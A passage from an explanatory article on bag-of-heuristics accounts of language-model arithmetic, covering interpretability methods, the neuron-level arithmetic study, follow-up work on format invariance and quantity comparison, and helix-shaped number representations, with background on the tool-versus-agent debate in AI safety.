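# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of how language models solve reasoning tasks

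## Background: rules, algorithms and search in a next-token predictor

Bag-of-heuristics accounts explain how language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve problems in arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. They hold that a model has learned many narrow rules, each only partly reliable, and that its answer is the combined result of those rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used the label to describe how four language models do simple arithmetic. Because language models learn by predicting text, the idea also bears on whether a model that predicted text better than any human would have to plan towards goals internally, or whether enough learned patterns could produce the same predictions.

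### Tools and agents

The answer matters for safety. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the first people to write about AI risk had no powerful systems to study, and one design they imagined was an agent, a machine that pursues a built-in goal without further human help. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that they had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. His example, in a passage reposted on a forum as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best but leaves the driving to the driver. He thought a very capable AI could work the same way. If so, people could ask it for plans or cures with no reason to expect it to deceive them. A base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, looks much like the tool he described.

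Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, had already rejected the idea. He had written that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what to learn and pick one answer from all the possible ones. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* added that a question-answering planner and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. The essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would outcompete tools at thinking as well as at acting.

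Language models gave this dispute a test case. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed treating them as predictive models of the world and getting useful work from them by carefully choosing what the models predict, but also warned of potentially fatal problems. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting everything on the Internet is harder than being a human, so the difficulty of the task does not top out at human intelligence. Researchers can now examine what happens inside these models, so part of what was a theoretical argument is now empirical.

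### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a short number such as 36 is often a single token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector through a series of layers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes transformers for readers outside computer science.

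Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. Given "36 + 59 =", the model has to predict what follows the equals sign, and information about 36 or 59 can reach the equals sign's position only through attention.

The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. An MLP neuron computes one number from the incoming vector, its activation, which is large for some inputs and close to zero for others. It then adds a fixed vector of its own, multiplied by that activation, to the running representation. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the fixed vectors are v₁, v₂, v₃, the output of the whole MLP is

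a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. A neuron that activates on certain sums, and whose fixed vector points towards "95", slightly raises the logit of 95, and small increases from many such neurons can add up.

Later layers in a transformer use the output of earlier ones, so the model can carry out steps in order. Any algorithm it learned would have to run through the same additions, so the amount of addition in that formula does not establish that the model uses a bag of heuristics.

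In a forward pass, a language model runs once from input to prediction and predicts one token. To write a sentence, it appends each predicted token to the text and runs again. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so a computation that needs more must be spread over several passes, with the model writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back. The training task does not determine what happens in those layers. Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. They also point out that chatbots are trained further on example conversations and human rankings, so findings about a base model may not hold for a chatbot built from it.

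### Four ways to add 36 and 59

A system could arrive at 95 in at least four ways.

A language model could solve an addition problem by *memorisation*, which means storing particular inputs with their answers, so that nothing carries over to new inputs. A full addition table for pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, but it doesn't include 136 + 59.

A model could also work out 36 + 59 by combining clues. Suppose one rule applies when the first number is in the thirties and the second is in the fifties, and raises the score of every answer from 80 to 98. Another applies when the final digits are 6 and 9, and raises every answer that ends in 5. After these two rules, 85 and 95 are tied for the highest score. A third rule applies when both numbers end in 5 or more, and raises every answer from 90 to 98, so 95 now scores highest. Each of these rules is a *heuristic*, a simple rule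 that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers. It is useful, but it isn't sufficient or always right. A *bag of heuristics* is a collection of many such rules, applied in no fixed order, whose small contributions add up to the answer.

Unlike stored answers, heuristics can work on sums the system wasn't trained on, but they also cause errors. If the upper-half rule responds by mistake to 34 + 55, the correct answer, 89, ties with every number from 90 to 98. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data.

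Column addition, by contrast, is an *algorithm*, a procedure whose steps give the right answer for every input of a given kind. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

Finally, the system could try candidate answers. It might use a rough guess to pick 93, 94, 95 and 96, subtract 59 from each in turn, and keep the one that leaves 36. *Search* means generating several possible actions or continuations, evaluating them and choosing by the result. As a theory of intelligence, search is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try alternatives and choose the best.

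These categories overlap more than the example suggests. Column addition relies on memorised sums of single digits, and partial rules can combine into an algorithm. If one rule always gives the correct last digit and another always narrows the sum to the correct range of ten consecutive numbers, the two together always give the correct answer. So a model that combines clues about size with clues about last digits may have a bag of heuristics or an algorithm made of simple parts, depending on how exact the parts are and how they combine. A high score on an addition test is compatible with both.

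Millière and Buckner describe a stricter standard, under which a network implements an algorithm if its internal states correspond to the algorithm's variables and changing a state has the same effect as changing the variable. For column addition, the model would need an internal state that corresponds to the carry, and switching that state from 1 to 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85. They note that the match is usually approximate in practice, and that for some networks no simple description fits better than "an aggregation of heuristics".

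### Search, look-ahead and goals

The word "planning" covers at least three things that can occur separately.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal process, not just its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of its weights, but the trained network may or may not do any search itself.

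*Goal-directed* describes a system whose outputs are chosen for, or reliably adapt towards, some outcome. A system can be goal-directed without doing any search. For example, a program could read its moves from a fixed table that lists a good move for every chess position. It would compare no alternatives, yet its moves would be aimed at winning and would respond well to whatever the opponent did. Such a table couldn't exist in practice for the whole of chess, but *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same 2019 work, observes that a few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger compared his own definition with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict its behaviour. The chess table meets Dennett's definition but not Hubinger's.

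*Look-ahead* means representing a later move or word and using it to choose the current one, whether or not the system compares alternatives. Someone who writes "an" because the next word will be "umbrella" is looking ahead, even if they considered no other noun. A system can also search without looking ahead, like the one that subtracts 59 from one candidate after another without representing any later step.

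Heuristics also do not rule out search. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky notes that a route planner cannot check every route. A standard method called A* decides which routes to extend by using a heuristic, a rough estimate of the remaining distance. Finding heuristics in a language model therefore does not settle whether they are part of a larger process such as search.

It is also unsettled how much any of this bears on danger. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps is harmless even though it uses search. Hubinger and colleagues assumed in 2019 that search would give a system coherent objectives, but conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. If it is not necessary, a predictor without search could still push consistently towards some outcome.

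### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers have two broad ways of studying a model's insides. They can read its activity, or they can change it.

The usual tool for reading a model's internal activity is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on that activity to detect some property of the input. Suppose researchers can use a probe to tell from the activity at the equals sign whether 36 + 59 is odd or even. The activity then contains that information, but the model may not use it. Activity that reflects the two numbers tends to reflect many facts about them, and the probe may have partly computed this one itself. Millière and Buckner make the same point with grammar. Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model's activity encodes a singular or a plural subject. To learn whether the model relies on that information, they have to erase it and check whether the model starts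 making verb agreement errors, which it did in one experiment.

*Ablation* switches off part of a network by setting a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Researchers then observe what the model can no longer do. The method is imprecise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activity on this prompt encodes that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it states a location. Ablation may destroy all of this information together, and the experimenter cannot tell which loss caused the model to fail.

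*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three forward passes. The first runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and the researcher saves the activity. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third runs the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activity at one layer and one position with the saved activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activity carried enough of the difference between the two landmarks to change the answer. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers can repeat this across the network to assemble a *circuit*, a small subset of components that carries out a particular task.

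The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can reveal. Both landmark prompts are English sentences about places, so patching between them won't reveal which parts of the model handle English or places in general. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest swapping in an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt to find where the model keeps track of the language. They also warn that the results apply only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

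Redundancy causes more trouble because, if either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disabling one changes nothing and both appear unused. Heimersheim and Nanda report that some models have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail, and that in one study these made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. In a bag of heuristics, several rules support the same answer, so removing one should have little effect, just as removing a rule that never did anything would. To distinguish a useful rule from an unused one, an experimenter has to remove many rules at once and check that performance drops specifically on the sums to which those rules apply.

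## Interventions on single neurons: the arithmetic study that named the account

In October 2024 Nikankin and colleagues ran this kind of removal test on models doing simple arithmetic. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, gave the bag-of-heuristics account its name. They asked whether language models do sums with an algorithm, such as adding in columns, or by memorisation, and concluded that the models do neither. At about the same time, other researchers reported many heuristics in a small model trained on the board game Othello.

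### Four models and their sums

The study covers Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are base models with no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt is two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four arithmetic signs between them, followed by an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Division ignores remainders, so the correct answer to 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The prompts contain no solved examples, and the model must answer in a single forward pass.

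The four models differ enormously in skill. This is the percentage of problems that each gets right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The division scores flatter the two weaker models, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

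Nikankin and colleagues worked mostly on Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on the other three models, with similar results. They looked for the circuit using only problems that the model answers correctly. This reduces noise, but it means the subtraction circuit they found in Pythia-6.9B describes the 4 per cent of cases in which the model succeeds.

They also chose numbers that the models read and write as single tokens, which in the Llama3 models means numbers up to about 1,000. The column method begins by splitting a number into digits, but a model that receives 226 as one token doesn't get the digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digit by digit might give different results. Such a model also has an easier task in each pass. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, point out that when Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit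 per token, adds 347 + 231, it has to produce only the 5 of 578 in its first pass.

### Locating the circuit

The experimenters used activation patching to find the circuit. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. Each component was either a whole MLP layer or an attention head, one of the units that make up the attention part of a layer. If a component matters, the output should shift from 158 towards 38.

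They measured the shift with a formula from an earlier study of arithmetic circuits by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. Let r be the correct answer and r′ the answer to the unrelated problem, and let P and P* be the model's probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

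Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. The first fraction, for 38, is 1 and the second, for 158, is 2, so the effect is their average, 1.5. Because both changes are relative, doubling the tiny probability of 38 contributes a third of the effect, even though the model is practically no more likely to answer 38. This doesn't seem to have distorted the search, since the same components scored highest when the experimenters applied the formula to logits.

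In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads had much effect. Three of them are used in all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the arithmetic sign or the second number to the position of the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, and multiplication needs 20. The MLPs in the second half of the network then do most of the computation at the equals sign. Consistent with this, a probe could read the correct answer with high accuracy only at that position and only from about layer 16 of 32.

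To check that the circuit was sufficient, the experimenters fixed everything outside it at its average activity over all the arithmetic problems. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. This ratio, NL, equals 1 when the correct answer is the model's top choice. The faithfulness of a circuit is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

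where NL(nothing) is the ratio when every component is at its average. A circuit that does no better than that scores 0, and one that matches the whole model scores 1.

The circuit in Llama3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96, with 0.90 for multiplication and 0.98 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96 per cent of the model's performance, but that doesn't mean the circuit got 96 per cent of the answers right. If NL(nothing) were 0.5, a faithfulness of 0.96 would mean that the correct answer's logit was 98 per cent of the highest logit, which could belong to a wrong answer.

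### From layers to neurons

The experimenters next patched the neurons in the later MLPs one at a time and found that only a few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept the 200 most important neurons in each of these 16 layers, about 1.5 per cent of the total, and fixed the rest at their averages. The important neurons were partly different for each operation, so the experimenters treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as having separate circuits of 3,200 neurons each.

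The study examined when each neuron activates and what it then adds. It ran the model on every pair of numbers and plotted the neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the plots showed clear stripes, bands or blocks. To see which number tokens the neuron promotes, the study converted its fixed output vector directly into logits, a technique called the logit lens.

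Some neurons respond to a feature of the answer and raise the logits of answers that have it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *direct heuristic*. For example, one neuron in layer 29 activates on subtractions whose answer is a multiple of 8, and the ten numbers whose logits it raises most, including 96, 192 and 384, are all multiples of 8.

Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers, for example when the first number is below 100. That alone gives little information about the answer, and the tokens such a neuron promotes often look random. The study calls these *indirect heuristics* and suggests that they supply features that later layers use. This complicates the description of the heuristics as a bag, because a rule must run before any rule that uses its output. The study shows in much more detail how direct heuristics contribute to an answer than how indirect ones do.

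### Five types of rule

After looking through many of these plots, the experimenters defined five types of heuristic. The first three can apply to either number in the problem or to the answer.

| Type | The neuron activates when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in a certain interval | the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a number leaves a certain remainder | the first number is even |
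| Digit pattern | a number has certain digits in certain places | a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | 68 − 68, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the answer is one of two to four unrelated values | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. If a rule applies to 1,000 problems, for example, the program takes the 1,000 problems on which the neuron is strongest and counts how many fit the rule. For direct heuristics, "strongest" means the activation multiplied by the amount the neuron adds to the correct answer's logit. If at least 60 per cent fit, the neuron gets the label, and one neuron can have several labels. The program labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

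That figure depends on choices the experimenters made. There is no ground truth for what a neuron does, so they chose the 0.6 threshold by checking a number of labels by hand. The threshold is easier to meet for a broad rule than for a narrow one. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that responds equally to even and odd numbers would still score about 50 per cent on that rule, and a slightly stronger response to even numbers would put it above the threshold. For a rule about remainders after division by 13, chance would give only about 8 per cent. There are also many rules a neuron could match, including 83 modulo rules for each number they can apply to.

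Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and that a method without this bias would be better. They could not interpret the remaining 9 per cent of neurons, which may follow rules that nobody has thought to name. The labels can also be slightly imprecise. For example, the ten numbers favoured by the "multiple of 8" neuron are all multiples of 16.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

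To illustrate how such rules could combine, suppose three of them apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to the logits it favours. The first comes from a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in layer 24, which activates on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that interval. The other two are of the kinds in the table. One raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, and the other raises the logits of numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3.

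The range rule gives a point to 31 numbers. Three of these, 158, 168 and 178, also end in 8 and get a second point. Only 158 gets the third point, because 168 is divisible by 3 and 178 leaves a remainder of 1. Some wrong answers get two points: 155 has the right size and the right remainder, and 188 has the right last digit and the right remainder but is too big. Adding up the points picks out 158, which no single rule does. In the real model, many more neurons contribute small, unequal amounts.

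If the neurons were perfectly reliable, these three rules would amount to an algorithm, because any 30 consecutive whole numbers include only one with a given last digit and a given remainder after division by 3. In the real model, some neurons fail to activate on problems that fit their rule, and others activate on problems that don't.

The word "heuristic" raises a further difficulty. A rule about a feature of the answer can work only if the model has computed that feature. To respond to "ends in 8", a neuron has to receive information about the 6 in 226 and the 8 in 68 and combine it correctly, which is already part of the subtraction. The grid of activations shows that the neuron tracks the last digit of the answer, but not how it does so. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) interpret a small group of such neurons in a related Llama model as components of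 a general method of addition.

### Removing the rules

A labelled neuron might still play no part in the model's answers. To test this, the experimenters chose one rule at a time and set all the neurons with that label to zero. They then gave the model 200 problems it had previously answered correctly, 100 to which the rule applies and 100 to which it doesn't.

Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent on the problems that fit the rule, and generally fell less on the others. One would expect this difference if the rules work as labelled.

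The model still got most of the problems right, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, many neurons don't activate on all the problems that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't affect some of those problems. Second, a bag of heuristics is expected to be redundant. In the illustration above, removing a one-point rule would leave 158 tied with a few other numbers, and any extra rule in its favour would break the tie.

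The experimenters therefore ran a second test, in which they removed several rules at once. For each problem, they used the two numbers and the correct answer to list the rules that should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell far more when they switched off the matching neurons. So the labels can be used to predict which neurons a particular problem depends on.

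This test is good evidence against one form of memorisation. If the model stored each sum separately, removing the neurons for "the answer is between 150 and 180" should not damage sums across that whole interval. The test is much weaker evidence against an algorithm. If the model had an exact method that found the size of the answer in one set of neurons and its last digit in another, removing neurons from either set would also damage exactly the sums that depend on them.

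The second test is also slightly circular, because the program assigns labels for direct heuristics according to how much a neuron contributes to the correct answer. Neurons whose rules fit 226 − 68 are therefore likely to be ones that push the model toward 158. Under almost any theory of how they came to do this, removing them should make 158 less likely. It is surprising, though, that simple labels such as "between 150 and 180" are enough to find these neurons.

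### Why the model gets sums wrong

Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong, which a correct algorithm would not do. Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of heuristics could fail. The model might have too few rules for a certain problem, or it might have enough rules but their combined support for the correct answer might be too weak.

The arithmetic study compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems it got wrong, so a lack of heuristics did not explain the errors. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. On the problems it got wrong, some neurons failed to activate when they should have, or raised the correct answer's logit only weakly.

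This fits the account, but the difference and the sample are both small. The errors also don't rule out an algorithm, since a network that carried out an exact method with slightly inaccurate parts would make mistakes too.

The errors also don't show how accurate a bag of heuristics can become. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to model training and design, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Llama3-70B gets 99 per cent of multiplications right, compared with 84 per cent for Llama3-8B, and the researchers suggest that the larger model has a more sophisticated version of the same mechanism. If they are right, scale and better training greatly improved multiplication without replacing the mechanism, though the larger model was worse at division.

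### How the rules developed in training

A model could start with one way of doing arithmetic and switch to another later in training. To check for this, the researchers used Pythia-6.9B, because its developers had released copies saved at many points in training. They examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest at which they judged the model's arithmetic good enough to study, to the final version at step 143,000.

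More of the final model's heuristic neurons were present at each later stage of training. Earlier stages also had heuristic neurons that later lost that role, but the ones that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at each stage.

The experimenters then repeated the second removal test on every version. Switching off 25 matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero in all of them, on problems the model had previously answered correctly. Switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons had much less effect. Nikankin and colleagues say on the project's website that this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism "unlikely".

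That conclusion holds best for Pythia itself, which never learned to subtract. Even at the end of training, it got only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. A model that reaches 97 per cent might get there by refining its early rules or by developing something more exact. The Llama3 results come only from finished models, so they don't settle which. The removal test also has the same weakness as before, because matching neurons would also matter in an algorithm made of simple parts.

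### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

All of these prompts were bare sums, but there was already some evidence that the rules were not tied to that one way of writing a problem. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 entries in an MLP's output in GPT-J by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 entries were the same for sums written in digits and the same kind of sums written in words. The overlap between sums and questions about facts was roughly the 10 per cent expected by chance.

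*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this neuron by neuron in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It presented each problem as a bare arithmetic expression, a short word problem and Python code. Format can greatly affect accuracy. The smallest model gets 21 per cent of multiplications right as bare expressions but 73 per cent as code.

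They found the most important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared on all three lists. The lists agreed most closely when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more often specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, lists of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer yielded a shared set that, on its own, preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. The experimenters left the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged in these tests, so the shared neurons are enough only if the rest of the network supplies them with the right information.

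The most striking experiment used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, such as a multiplication it got right in Python but wrong as plain arithmetic. The experimenters copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. In multiplication it corrected 80 to 85 per cent. The results for division were less consistent. Copying from word problems corrected about 90 per cent of the errors, but copying from code became less effective as the set of neurons grew. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the errors.

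Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment shows that these neurons carry the answer in a form the model can use in any of the formats. But the copied activity comes from a run in which the model solved the same problem, so it already contains the solution. The failure could start earlier in the computation, for instance in an attention head that failed to find the two numbers in a word problem.

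They also ran the labelling program from the 2024 study on the neurons. In the largest model, it labelled 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition, 761 of 803 for subtraction, all 733 for multiplication and 424 of 768 for division. A neuron's labels overlapped substantially across formats, and far more than when the experimenters shuffled them at random. But a neuron had exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats only 54 per cent of the time for addition, and 20 to 25 per cent of the time for the other operations.

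So the rules are more general than stored strings of text. If a model had memorised "36 + 59 =" as a string, we would not expect it to use the same neurons for a word problem about the total of 36 apples and 59 pears. An algorithm for addition would also work regardless of wording, so these results favour both heuristics and algorithms over memorisation but don't show which of the two the model uses.

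### Testing heuristics against the correct rule

In all this work, researchers found neurons first and then looked for rules to describe them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) started with the rules. They chose a task whose correct rule they could write down, listed simpler rules that sometimes fail, and asked which of them best predicts what a model does.

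The task is to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Let the two numerals be r₁ and r₂, and let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of their units in metres. The first quantity is larger whenever this sum is positive:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute about +1.96, because 110 is much larger than 1.2. The units contribute −2, because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The margin is therefore −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Sasaki and colleagues count a rule as a heuristic if it uses a simple cue and gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. "Choose the larger numeral" and "choose the larger unit" are both heuristics by this definition. The sign of the margin is not, because it always gives the right answer.

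One study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on comparing lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. The models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other and got steadily worse as the two got closer in size. Errors were concentrated in pairs where the quantity with the larger number had the smaller unit.

To compare explanations, they measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other and tried to predict this preference from different sets of cues. The table shows the share of the variation in preferences that each set explains for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In "close pairs", the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

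| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, which gives the correct rule | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities converted to a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| The same two differences, in coarse steps of size | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The two simple cues predict the model's preferences well even among close pairs, where the correct rule predicts almost nothing. The cues need to be coarse for this to work. A prediction that uses the exact sizes of the two differences explains only 0.06 of the variation among close pairs, as expected, because the exact differences add up to the margin. The model behaves as if it registers which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, but weighs the two facts only roughly.

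A model that applied the correct rule might switch abruptly from one answer to the other as the margin crosses zero, and the weighted sums used for these predictions would fit such a switch badly. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with S-shaped curves and with small neural networks. With the curves, the margin became the best predictor over all pairs, but among close pairs it still did poorly and the two differences did much better. So the case for heuristics rests mainly on the close pairs, the only ones on which the correct rule and a rough combination of cues often disagree.

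They also used a method that finds the part of a model's activity corresponding to a chosen variable. With it, they replaced the difference between the numerals with its value from one prompt and the difference between the units with its value from another. This changed the model's answer as predicted more often than replacing the two converted quantities, or replacing the numerals and units one by one. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where all the information needed for the answer first becomes available.

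This experiment supports only part of the claim. It suggests that the models compare numerals with numerals and units with units, rather than mainly converting both quantities to a common unit first. But the experimenters predicted each new answer by adding the two differences exactly, which is the correct rule, so a model that subtracted and added precisely could also pass the test. The models' errors on close pairs are the evidence that they combine the cues approximately, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact computation may exist alongside heuristics in the same model.

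## Studies of number representations: heuristics or an algorithm in parts?

Nikankin and colleagues started from single neurons, while other researchers have started by studying how a model represents a number such as 36 and what it then does with that representation. Several of these researchers concluded that models add by a definite method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as two camps, one with evidence for algorithms and the other for heuristics. The camps have often studied the same models and found similar neurons, so they disagree partly about what to call those neurons.

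### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent right. GPT-J and Pythia got only 23 and 30 per cent right in the neuron study, but that study used numbers up to 300 and prompts that contained only the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions, which raised accuracy considerably.

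They first ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves, to the activity after the first layer. The strongest waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so the model's representation of 36 has something in common with those of 26, 46 and 56. A *Fourier feature* represents a number by its position on a circle of a given period. A circle of period 10 is like a ten-hour clock, with 36 at the same place as 6. A circle of period 2 has two places, one for even numbers and one for odd.

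Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a part of the representation that grows roughly in a straight line with the number, at least up to 99. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, which works like a spiral staircase: each full turn brings you back above the same spot, one floor higher. Their formula combines one line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

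The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activity, turns them into a vector of the size the model uses.

Repeating waves are weak evidence on their own. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a probe could read a number's last digit from its representations no better than chance, while the same kind of probe worked well on the transformer. A peak therefore doesn't establish that the last digit is available in a usable form, let alone that the model uses it.

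Kantamneni and Tegmark's better evidence comes from activation patching. While the model worked on a sum such as 21 + 59, they replaced its activity for 21 with either the activity saved from 36 or the helix formula's approximation of it. They then compared how much each raised the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. At the best layer, the saved activity raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. An approximation using nine components from principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But principal component analysis did better than the helix on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the representation probably contains structure that the formula leaves out.

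### Adding by turning

Numbers represented as positions on a circle can be added by rotation. On a clock, for example, moving the hour hand forward five hours from 9 brings it to 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add this way, and they call the method the Clock, a name from earlier research on small networks trained on modular addition.

On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees, six steps past a whole number of turns, and 59 is at 324 degrees, nine steps past. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 degrees is five steps, the sum of 36 and 59 ends in 5.

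The network has no angles to add, only coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of each angle. It could combine them with a standard identity, in which a and b are now the two angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For 36, the cosine is −0.809 and the sine is −0.588. For 59, they are 0.809 and −0.588. The identity gives −0.654 − 0.346 = −1 for the cosine of the sum. The matching identity for the sine, sin a cos b + cos a sin b, gives 0. On the circle, 5 is at the point (−1, 0), directly opposite 0.

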